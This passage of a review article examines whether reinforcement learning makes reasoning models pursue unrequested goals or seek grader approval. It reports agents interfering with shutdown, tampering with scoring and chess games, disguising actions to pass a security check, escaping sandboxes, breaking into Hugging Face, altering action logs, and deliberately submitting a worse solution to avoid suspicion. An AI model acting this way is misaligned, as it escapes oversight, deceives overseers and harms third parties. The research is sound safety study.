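Averaging several attempts also reduced error-incoherence. The researchers drew 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini and compared the averages of groups of different sizes. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same. If bias² and variance are both 0.10, for example, averaging ten attempts cuts the variance to 0.01 and the error-incoherence from 0.50 to 0.09. An agent usually can't use this method because actions such as sending an email can't be repeated and averaged.

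### Small transformers that imitate an optimizer

Hägele and colleagues also wanted to know whether a model learns what to aim for sooner than it learns to get there reliably. They trained small transformers, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The function was

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

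where x is a position in four dimensions, b is the lowest point, and the matrix A makes the function much steeper in some directions than in others. The transformers learned to predict the optimizer's next step from its current position, with the numbers written out as digits.

After training, each transformer took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting positions. Each step now began where the last had ended, so errors could build up. The larger transformers finished closer to the lowest point. But as size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so inconsistency made up a larger share of the remaining error. The researchers conclude that the transformers learned the right objective before they could reliably pursue it over many steps.

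This set-up is much cleaner than a language model answering science questions, because the goal is unambiguous. But the transformers learned by copying steps, whereas reinforcement learning would have rewarded them for reaching the lowest point. A model trained on outcomes might learn to correct its course after a bad step, because attempts that recover would earn more reward. The transformers also always chose their most probable output, so the variance here comes from different starting positions rather than repeated attempts at the same problem.

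### Does a higher ratio mean a less dangerous model?

Hägele and colleagues see their results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like AIs coherently pursuing a goal nobody trained them to have. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry, and lets the plant melt down. The paper drew a lot of criticism, much of it about whether error-incoherence can support that conclusion.

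Error-incoherence is variance divided by error, so it can rise while every kind of error falls. If a model's error is 0.30 and its variance is 0.15, its error-incoherence is 0.5. If a better model has an error of 0.05 and a variance of 0.04, its error-incoherence is 0.8. By this measure, the second model is more incoherent, although it is far more reliable and has about a quarter of the variance.

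Hägele and colleagues reply that this is intentional, since they want to know what the remaining failures look like, not how often they occur. After the criticism, they revised their account to make this explicit and now refer to incoherence in errors rather than incoherence in general. With that change, the measure describes mistakes reasonably well. It still gives little reassurance about a very capable model, because a small consistent error might matter more than a larger random one.

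Harder questions also tend to get longer reasoning, so difficulty alone could explain the link between length and error-incoherence. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this. To hold the question fixed, they also split the attempts at each question by whether they were above or below that question's median length. The longer attempts were much more incoherent, although the two groups were about equally accurate. They found the same pattern when they split coding runs by the number of actions.

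This comparison controls for differences in difficulty between questions, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning causes inconsistency. A question might have one wrong answer that a short argument can support and three that need a long one. Longer attempts would then give more varied wrong answers whichever model was answering. Attempts might also run long because they have already gone wrong. The results for reasoning budgets support this second explanation, since making a model think longer slightly reduced its error-incoherence.

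A bigger problem is inferring inconsistent goals from inconsistent answers. A small model that always picks the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has a high bias, but it probably lacks knowledge rather than having the wrong goal. An agent can also act differently in identical situations while keeping the same goal. A skilled poker player, for example, varies when to bluff so that opponents can't predict it.

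A model with a hidden goal might not make any relevant errors. A schemer, for example, would answer science questions correctly and pass the unit tests. If it ever acted on its goal consistently, its measured bias would be high, but only on a task where the researchers knew the correct behaviour. Hägele and colleagues accept that they need tasks with clear targets, and that this limits what they can say about hidden or open-ended goals.

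They also think the measure does not rule out one kind of consistent failure. Bias can arise because the model misses the training objective or because the developers chose the wrong objective. They believe the objectives in their own tasks were not seriously wrong. When a task's objective is seriously wrong, they expect this to cause most of the error in very capable models, so they recommend more work on reward hacking.

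### The same model with reasoning on and off

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reasoning, because the main experiments include only models that reason. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used Qwen3, which can answer with or without a chain of thought using the same weights. He sampled eight answers to each problem from the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions on five benchmarks.

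His measure, the collision index, is the probability that two wrong answers to a problem are the same:

C = Σ n_a (n_a − 1) / (n (n − 1))

where n is the number of wrong answers and n_a is the number that give the particular wrong answer a. If a model gives five wrong answers, and three of them are 12 while the others are 7 and 9, the index is (3 × 2) / (5 × 4) = 0.3.

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often when reasoning was switched on. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the index of this agreement rose from 0.379 to 0.509 for the smaller model and from 0.297 to 0.487 for the larger one. The smaller model produced only 339 different answers with reasoning, compared with 522 without it. Because a model makes fewer mistakes when it reasons, the two modes might have failed on different problems, so Althoubi repeated the analysis on problems where both modes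 had made at least two errors. Wrong answers still matched more often with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough data. Many of the individual differences were uncertain.

This result and that of Hägele and colleagues can both be true, despite the apparent conflict, because the two studies measure different things. Althoubi measures whether wrong answers agree with one another, which error-incoherence doesn't capture, as the example with 90% A and 10% B showed. He also compares reasoning with no reasoning, whereas Hägele and colleagues compare longer reasoning with shorter. A model could settle on one wrong answer more often when it reasons and still be less consistent on the attempts where it reasons for unusually long.

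Althoubi's design is close to the ideal comparison, but it tests the use of a chain of thought rather than the training. Both modes of Qwen3 went through the same training, so any effect of reinforcement learning on the weights is present in both.

Other comparisons are less well controlled. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 38 models a graduate economics exam in five rounds, with and without a misleading passage in the questions. The passage made 37 of them less accurate. With the passage included, models with no reasoning mode tended to repeat the same wrong answer from round to round, while models that reason by default changed their answers slightly more than they did without it. The reasoning models were therefore less consistent when misled. However, the changes were small, and the models differed in much more than whether they reasoned.

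In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking was the most consistent model, scoring 74.0% for consistency and 80.3% for accuracy. GPT-4o Mini was the least consistent, scoring 24.0% and 39.7%. This gap is hard to attribute to reasoning, since Opus 4.6 is a far more capable model than GPT-4o Mini. Turning on extended thinking raised Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 3 percentage points and worsened its performance in several categories.

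### Contradictions and drifting goals

A better test of whether a model has stable aims would ignore harmless differences between its answers and count only contradictions. If a user asks the spreadsheet agent for last year's total, the agent might use the calendar year on one attempt and the financial year on another, because the request is ambiguous. A model's choice may also vary when a researcher forces it to pick between two options and it has no preference. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, argue that many studies mistake this kind of ambiguity and indifference for incoherence. They cite an experiment on whose lives a model would save, in which GPT-4o always chose a neutral option when it was offered one.

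Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions that either have high stakes or have an obviously good answer. They asked each model every question 20 times. Another model then sorted the answers into groups, putting two answers in different groups if no single agent could sincerely hold both. They measured the spread as

H = −Σ p_k log p_k

where p_k is the share of answers in group k. The value e^H can be read as the number of positions the model holds. It is 1 if all 20 answers agree, 2 if they split evenly between two positions, and about 1.4 if 18 answers take one position and two take another.

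The leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 1.06. Depending on the model, they took the same position in all 20 answers for 71% to 94% of the questions. Graham and colleagues designed the test to flag only glaring contradictions, so they don't claim that these models are coherent in general. But they suggest that some of the apparent incoherence in earlier studies was ambiguity or indifference. They also reanalysed the raw data from *The Hot Mess of AI* and report that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend.

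The models that did badly were versions of GPT-4.1 that researchers had fine-tuned on narrow material, such as insecure code. When asked 20 times to describe itself, the insecure-code version gave five incompatible identities. Adding written reasoning to the training examples made three of these models more consistent, though still less so than the leading models. For two other models, trained on politically slanted economics answers, mixing in ordinary data brought consistency back to normal. These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they provide little direct evidence about reinforcement learning. But they show that further training can make a model less consistent, especially when that training is narrow, whereas most developers' reinforcement learning covers many kinds of task.

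A model that answers short questions consistently may not keep to one goal through a long task. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tests this in a stock-trading simulation, where an agent has to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits while under pressure to do something else. Most recent models kept to the goal under this pressure. But when the researchers gave them a history in which a weaker agent had already drifted from the goal, the models often continued the drift instead of correcting it.

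The experiment doesn't compare models before and after reinforcement learning, so training to reason may or may not explain their resistance. The failures are easier to interpret, because an agent with a firm preference for profit should have gone back to pursuing it whatever the earlier agent had done. Many of these agents seem instead to have inferred their goal from everything in their context, including another agent's mistakes. In a long task, much of that context is the model's own earlier work, so one early departure from the goal could affect everything it does afterwards.

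## Do reasoning models take more unrequested steps to reach a goal?

An agent asked to find last year's total might take steps the user didn't request, such as reading the finance director's mail, hiding what it did or keeping itself running, because they help it find the total. Two direct comparisons gave conflicting results on whether training models to reason makes such steps more common. In one, released reasoning models described them more often than RLHF models did, while in the other, a single model described them less often after reinforcement learning than before. Records of agents at work in 2026 leave little doubt that some recent reasoning models go far beyond what people ask for, but they are weaker evidence about which part of the training is responsible.

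### Scenarios about instrumental goals

The benchmark InstrumentalEval (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models trained directly with reinforcement learning, such as o1, pursue instrumental goals more than RLHF models do. Its 76 written scenarios cover six kinds of behaviour: avoiding shutdown, breaking into computer systems, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deceiving people. The model writes what it would do in each scenario, and another language model judges whether the answer shows the behaviour.

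*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer and Instrumental Goals* (2025), a reading group's notes on a study comparing reasoning models with RLHF models, reports that the reasoning models scored higher very consistently. The reading group also criticises the comparison because the researchers did not train a reasoning model themselves, so they could not control for other differences between the models. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 are the only pair the group accepts, because DeepSeek has said it built R1 on V3. o1 may be based on GPT-4o, but there is no firm evidence of this, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no counterpart. Even the DeepSeek pair doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, since R1 also went through a supervised training stage.

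The reading group's other objection is that the scenarios seem to push models towards the behaviour. In one, the model is organising a climate conference that some influential sceptics plan to attend. The model has to list its planned actions, "including any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice". A model that follows instructions well will think of such steps. If reasoning models are better at following instructions, they could score higher for that reason alone.

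The wording matters a great deal. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) tested six Qwen3 models on scenarios with one of two short endings added. One ending told the model to prioritize completing its objective without interruption, and the other forbade deception, resisting shutdown, copying itself and similar steps. GPT-5.2 judged the answers.

| Qwen3 model | Rate with the encouraging ending | Rate with the forbidding ending |
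|---|---|---|
| 4B base | 65.9% | 23.5% |
| 4B instruct | 71.8% | 4.2% |
| 4B thinking | 81.7% | 9.9% |
| 30B base | 60.0% | 25.4% |
| 30B instruct | 81.7% | 2.8% |
| 30B thinking | 73.2% | 4.2% |

With the encouraging ending, the smaller thinking model scored higher than its instruct counterpart, but the larger one scored lower. With the forbidding ending, both thinking models scored slightly higher, though Hoscilowicz warns against drawing conclusions from differences of a few points. Changing the ending changed these models' rates by 68 to 79 points, far more than the difference between thinking and instruct models. These results don't show what the models would do without either ending, which is closer to what He and colleagues tested.

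### Sixteen checkpoints of one model

Following one model through its training gives a cleaner comparison. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave the 76 scenarios to 16 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 reasoning model. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted an answer as showing the behaviour if it scored at least 0.5. These are nine of the checkpoints.

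| Checkpoint | Answers counted, out of 76 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised training | 19 | 25.0% |
| After preference training | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 175 | 26 | 34.2% |
| Step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Step 275 | 29 | 38.2% |
| Step 600 | 24 | 31.6% |
| Step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Step 1,375 | 13 | 17.1% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% |

Alparslan and colleagues conclude that the behaviour rises early in reinforcement learning and then falls below its starting level. The fall is fairly well supported. Between the supervised checkpoint and the final model, 13 scenarios stopped producing the behaviour and 3 started. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

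The early rise is less convincing. Most of it had already happened when reinforcement learning began, and the peak at step 200 is well above the checkpoints on either side. That peak may be due to chance, because with only 76 scenarios its 95% confidence interval runs from 34% to 58%. A simpler reading is that the rate rose during preference training, stayed roughly level for the first few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, and then fell. Even the rise during preference training is uncertain, since the model started showing the behaviour in 18 scenarios but stopped in 8.

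The researchers also tested two checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter model. Its rate fell from 35.5% after supervised training to 22.4% at the end of training. The behaviour stopped in 17 scenarios and started in 7, which is weaker evidence of a decline than for the smaller model. Without a checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning, we also can't tell which stage lowered the rate.

As a check, Gemini 2.0 Flash also scored all the smaller model's answers. The two judges agreed on 68.75% of answers on average, ranging from 55% at the peak to 88% for the final model. Alparslan and colleagues call this moderate agreement and advise caution about the exact rates, but their figures suggest a bigger problem. At 10 of the 16 checkpoints, the number of answers the judges agreed on exactly matched the number GPT-4o had left uncounted, and at the other six the numbers differed by at most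 three. For the final model, for example, GPT-4o counted 9 of the 76 answers, leaving 67 uncounted, and the judges agreed on 67.

That is what would happen if Gemini had counted no answers. The average gap between the two judges' scores for the final model, 0.224, also equals GPT-4o's average score. The simplest explanation is that Gemini scored almost everything close to zero, either because it applied a much stricter standard or because something went wrong in the scoring. In either case, its scores can't confirm that the rate rose and fell, so the result depends on GPT-4o alone.

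### Unfinished reasoning and a missing penalty

Alparslan and colleagues limited each response to 1,024 tokens, while OLMo 3's answers during reinforcement learning averaged more than 10,000. Its answers to these scenarios were probably shorter than those to competition mathematics, but many may still have been cut off. In those cases, GPT-4o would have judged the beginning of the model's reasoning rather than what it decided to do.

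The 1,024-token limit might explain part of the fall in the later checkpoints' rates. Ettinger and colleagues report that the smaller model's responses got slightly shorter early in reinforcement learning and then slowly longer. This roughly matches a rate that stays high at first and then falls, since a model that takes longer to reach a plan is less likely to state one in its first 1,024 tokens. But the model was already writing very long responses before reinforcement learning, so the limit probably affected every checkpoint. Alparslan and colleagues do not report how many responses reached it.

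Such limits can greatly change results. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), a limit of 256 tokens cut off 98.6% of Qwen3-8B's responses to school mathematics problems when reasoning was on. The model got 18.0% of the problems right, compared with 87.5% with reasoning off. It needed a limit of 2,048 tokens to do as well with reasoning on as with it off.

OLMo 3's choices also depend on how long it can reason. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) tested it on decisions in which the cost of one option varied. With reasoning off, the model chose that option 79% of the time at the lowest cost and 73% of the time at 32 times that cost, while a reference policy's rate fell from 77% to 7%. When the model could reason for up to 8,192 tokens, it was about as sensitive to cost as the reference policy. An experiment that cut off its reasoning could therefore misrepresent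 what it would choose. Researchers could find out whether this happened in InstrumentalEval by repeating the test with a limit of 32,000 tokens and judging only the final answers.

Part of the researchers' explanation for the fall also doesn't match how OLMo 3 was trained. They suggest that this kind of training may narrow a model's behaviour, partly because a constraint, the KL penalty, keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself. But OLMo 3's reinforcement learning had no KL penalty. Preference training does compare the model with an earlier version, and the rate rose during that stage.

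Another suggestion is that training a model on mathematical answers and programs that can be checked gives it little reason to seek resources or deceive anyone. This is more plausible, although a language model scored the answers to about a fifth of the prompts. Safety training doesn't explain the pattern well either, because about 12,000 of the 200,000 prompts for preference training were about safety, whereas the prompts for reinforcement learning had no safety category. Alparslan and colleagues also suggest that training may have made such answers less likely without removing whatever produces them.

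### Reward hacking by agents

A model's written answers may not show whether it would carry out a deceptive plan or break a rule to finish a job. In 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested models that could act on a computer. It asked agents to beat a very strong chess program, and some reasoning models, including an early version of o1, tampered with the game. In a second experiment, agents were working through mathematics problems when they learned that the computer was about to shut down. Some, notably o3, interfered with the shutdown and kept working.

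Critics replied that these agents had conflicting instructions, since they had a task to finish and were not clearly told that allowing the shutdown mattered more. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that a clearer instruction stopped the behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Palisade found that clearer instructions also helped with other models but did not always stop the behaviour.

METR also reported in 2025 that o3 and other recent models sometimes tampered with the scoring of software tasks instead of doing the work. This behaviour, called reward hacking, is much older than reasoning models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent from about a decade ago that played a boat-racing game by circling the course to collect the same targets instead of finishing the race. More capable models find more complicated hacks. During one recent training run, OpenAI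 asked an agent to recreate a software package. After briefly considering whether this was allowed, the agent found a way to access the original package, copied it and received a high reward.

OpenAI also examined a training run that contributed to one of its internal research models. As the run went on, agents increasingly searched for hidden files or evaluation code, inspected system settings and tested the limits of their tools. The training then reinforced this behaviour. Agents also communicated with each other without authorisation more often, including by sharing data.

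This is the closest thing to direct evidence that reinforcement learning made unrequested steps more common in a leading model. The evidence is limited because OpenAI chose the run after a serious incident and had tuned its monitoring to detect these kinds of behaviour. The company also reports no comparison with a run in which such steps never led to reward.

OLMo 3's rate fell during reinforcement learning, while the rate in OpenAI's run rose, possibly because the training tasks differed. OLMo 3 mostly answered prompts in a single response, so it had no hidden files to find. OpenAI's agents had computers to explore, and searching them sometimes led to a higher reward. By the selection argument, training should make unrequested steps more common where they raise the reward and have little direct effect on them elsewhere. Nobody has yet tested this by training copies of one model in both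 kinds of environment.

### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described an internal model that was trained to work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside its sandbox.

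In one case, a model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on a public website. The model followed the contest's instructions, spending an hour finding a way round the restrictions on outside access before submitting its results. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

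In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A security check blocked its first attempt, so it disguised what it was doing and got past the check. It told the user that it was doing this. OpenAI points out that each step can look acceptable by itself even when the whole sequence leads to something nobody would have approved.

OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from these failures, trained it further and added a monitor that evaluates whole sessions instead of single actions as they unfold. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention of the new safeguards. In a replay of earlier sessions, the monitor missed only incidents that OpenAI judged minor. In one of these, the model found that a resource had disappeared and started searching other computers without a good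 reason.

### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious case so far began in July 2026, when OpenAI ran a benchmark called ExploitGym with fewer safeguards than its released products have. In ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but many found ways around both restrictions, and some broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

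OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research study the agents' messages and reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up, and about 700 of them joined the attack. These were a minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. But of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, over 90% soon took part.

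At the end of July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers to help them pass the test. METR later found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the flags. But after reading a paper about ExploitGym, they believed that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. The attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it.

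The agents were wrong about the check, because OpenAI's version of the test checked only for the flag. Agents that already had the flag could have submitted it and passed. Some continued the attack for days after finding the right flag, and OpenAI says none of this improved their scores.

Many of the agents had tasks that could not be done as intended, because the flaw they had to use was not exploitable. Before the incident, 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI found that agents rarely gave up even when a task looked impossible, and that some took greater risks as they spent more effort on it. One would expect this behaviour if the agents' training rewarded success and gave no credit for reporting that a task couldn't be done.

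The agents also pursued some of the classic instrumental goals. They collected access and credentials that might be useful later, and some stopped thinking about their own tasks while doing so. At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% managed it in small tests. In the cases METR saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

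Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group, which is harder to explain. They volunteered for experiments that could end their run, sometimes under pressure from other agents. An agent pursuing only its own score would have little reason to do this, unless it had already concluded it would fail. METR attributes much of the cooperation to a general inclination to help other agents. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication began as a habit carried over from training in which agents were allowed to work together. Agents also took on goals from one another's messages, much as the trading agents in *Inherited Goal Drift* continued another agent's departure from its goal.

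The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The three researchers had six days on site and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI systems that often made mistakes. Their account of the main events is well supported, but some of the percentages are rough.

### Confusion, weak safeguards or greater skill?

In the programming contest, the model had two incompatible instructions about where to post its results, and it followed one of them. This explains why it tried to use the public website, but not why it spent an hour getting past a restriction that blocked it from doing so. ExploitGym may have confused agents in a different way, because it asks them to attack software, which may make further attacks seem normal. But the agents' reasoning shows that many recognised a limit. One wrote that its instructions were to "exploit target, not external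 HF", meaning Hugging Face.

A model might also forget a restriction that it read hours earlier. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training one to remember them kept it aligned for longer. Forgetting therefore causes some of these failures, but it can't explain cases where a model tells the user it is getting round a security check, or where agents note that Hugging Face is outside their task and attack it anyway.

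Weak safeguards made the incident worse. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the safeguards on its released products would have detected it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had also missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Better safeguards would have stopped the agents sooner, but they would not have changed what the agents were trying to do.

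Greater skill is the hardest explanation to rule out. OpenAI says that earlier models in the contest were less persistent, but also that they failed to find a way around the restrictions. A model that would have used a workaround but couldn't find one leaves almost the same record as a model that was unwilling to look. Counting attempts instead of successes would help, since OpenAI describes earlier models as stopping when they met a restriction. This would only partly solve the problem, because the number of attempts also depends on skill.

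Longer runs also give a model more opportunities to take unauthorised steps. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking one each time it acts would take at least one in about 5% of tasks that need 50 actions, and in about 95% of tasks that need 3,000. The number of incidents per task would rise steeply even if the model were no more inclined to break rules. OpenAI has not published the rate of unauthorised steps per action for its long-running model or for earlier ones.

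Comparing models of similar size could separate the effect of training from the effect of scale. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for only about 5% of the activity, by Greenblatt's estimate. Differences in training might have made one model much more likely to join. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how many agents of each kind were running, so outsiders can't calculate the rate of activity per agent. OpenAI could run both models, and checkpoints from before and after their reinforcement learning, on the same impossible tasks. It could then count how often each one tries to get round a restriction when it is also free to report that the task can't be done.

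## Does the training teach models to pursue the grader's approval?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days trying to learn how a scorer worked. They seem to have wanted to satisfy it, but one incident can't show whether reinforcement learning taught them to want that. Apollo Research and OpenAI tested the question more directly in a study published in July 2026. In one OpenAI training run, later checkpoints were more likely than earlier ones to do what they believed the grader rewarded, even when they believed users or developers wanted the opposite.

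### Hacking, seeking and thinking about graders

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one example, a user asked a late checkpoint of o3 for an odd number, but a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model gave an even number. The definition also counts evaluators and monitors as graders, so it covers a released model that behaves well only because it thinks somebody is checking.

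Reward hacking differs from reward-seeking because it describes what a model does, whatever the reason. A model can cheat out of habit, without representing a grader, and a reward-seeker that thinks its grader wants honest work may never cheat.

A model can also reason about its grader without trying to please it, and may ignore the grader's preferences or act against them. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario's story. For example, while deciding whether to falsify a log, a model considered whether another language model would score its answer for believability.

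Metagaming became more common while OpenAI was training o3 to solve problems, before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model remarked that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no alignment tasks. Metagaming in the broader sense also rose on difficult engineering tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend, because metagaming rose in the log scenario while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

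But more reasoning about graders did not always change the model's actions. In one scenario, the model could give an AI safety board false answers about its interest in power. Over training, it considered more and more things that might earn reward, yet it took misaligned actions about as often at the end as at the start. Højmark and colleagues found the opposite mismatch in tests designed to bring out reward-seeking. Two o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Counting mentions of graders is therefore a poor way to measure reward-seeking.

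### Changing what a model believes about its grader

If a model is trying to please its grader, its behaviour should change when its beliefs about the grader change. Researchers can check this by describing the grader's preferences in the prompt, but capable models can recognise that they are being tested. In one transcript from such an experiment, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code that users supposedly preferred.

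Højmark and colleagues therefore put the beliefs into the model by training it on invented documents, a method called synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model wrote thousands of articles, memos and manuals set in a world where, for instance, OpenAI's code grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python. One is the transcript of a fictional staff meeting that presents double quotation marks as part of OpenAI's core values. The documents describe only what people and graders prefer, so they contain no AI behaviour for the model to copy.

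Instilling only the belief that the grader likes comprehensions is not enough to show whether a model pursues the grader's approval, because the model might assume that users like them too and write them for the users' sake. In early experiments, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership made a similar inference. It read documents about a fictional European law on coding style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and followed it.

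To prevent this, the researchers set the grader against another authority. They fine-tune one copy of a checkpoint on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer for-loops, the longer way to write the same thing. A second copy gets documents with the two preferences swapped. Each side of the conflict has about 4,600 documents and 10 million tokens. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, and the researchers calculate

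gap = R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f)

where R is the share of programs that use feature f, G is the grader, D is the opposing authority, and ¬f is the alternative to f. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 points in the grader's favour. A model that gives both authorities equal weight, or ignores both, has a gap of zero. A model that sides with users has a negative gap.

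When averaging over several tasks and features, the researchers replace each rate R with its log-odds, log(R / (1 − R)). The example then gives 0.847 − (−0.405) = 1.252. The conversion matters when a rate is already near 0% or 100% and has little room to move. A change from 95% to 99% counts as 1.65, while one from 50% to 54% counts as only 0.16.

### Four checkpoints of o3

The researchers applied this method to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities-focused reinforcement learning. They used three choices of coding style and all six pairings of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional European law. With two directions for each combination, they fine-tuned 36 models per checkpoint. They tested each model on 14 kinds of programming task.

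On average, the grader's advantage over each of the three other authorities grew from the early to the late checkpoint. When two of those other authorities conflicted, the gap between them stayed small and changed comparatively little. The growth in the grader's advantage was clearest on short Python problems and on a task that involves breaking a promise. Results were mixed on realistic programming exercises and on tasks with an ethical dilemma, and the grader's advantage over users probably shrank on the dilemmas.

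The small gaps between other authorities are weaker support than they may seem. Suppose a model sides with the grader whenever it remembers the documents, and has no preference between users and leadership. If it remembers them in 20% of attempts early in training and 60% later, its grader gap triples from 20 points to 60, while the gap between users and leadership stays at zero. Better memory alone would look like growing loyalty to the grader. Højmark and colleagues considered this and other explanations, including longer reasoning, and report that none adequately accounts for the rise.

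Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In Broken Promises Coding, an agent gets the access it needs only if it promises a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't finish the task without that tool. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse.

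| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The documents made the late checkpoint honest when it believed that the grader wanted honesty, even though its developers supposedly wanted the task done. They did not teach it to be dishonest, because it had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of them. In a second scenario, where the model is under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

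This result counts against, but doesn't refute, Turner's prediction that standard reinforcement learning won't produce reward optimizers. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader preferred honesty, it kept its promise in about nine out of ten attempts, which meant giving up the task. But Turner asked for such choices across varied tasks, and for attempts to influence the reward signal itself, which this experiment did not test.

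### How far to trust the measurement

Højmark and colleagues first tested their method on three versions of GPT-OSS-120B, a large open model from OpenAI. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to incomplete training, since the original model already favoured the grader and the training had moved it towards users.

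A more independent check came from two models that Redwood Research had trained with RLVR on programming tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the test files. If learning to cheat makes a model give more weight to its grader in general, these models should have larger gaps than the originals, even on an unrelated matter such as list comprehensions, and they did. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for GPT-OSS-120B and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned. Redwood Research also had the impression that GPT-OSS-120B learned reward-seeking faster than Kimi did.

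The rise from 33 to 86 is more informative than the 33 by itself. The documents about the grader might be more convincing than those about users, which would inflate the gap for any model, but that can't easily explain why the same documents had a much larger effect after training.

Other limits are harder to overcome. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The method measures a fine-tuned copy rather than the original model, so it assumes the documents changed only the intended beliefs. A gap of zero in a new model would be hard to interpret, because the researchers had to revise their documents and training settings many times before the method worked reliably. Future models might also notice that the beliefs are false.

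The method also can't show why a model wants approval. A schemer, in Redwood Research's terms, would follow the grader's preferences to protect a long-term goal, while another model might value approval for its own sake. Both would have a large gap as long as they thought a grader was present. They would differ once grading no longer mattered to them, but the study doesn't test that situation.

### Grader awareness in Claude models

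Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. In some of these episodes, the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. They also cite Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, which describes a model that got the correct answers without permission and then handed in a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

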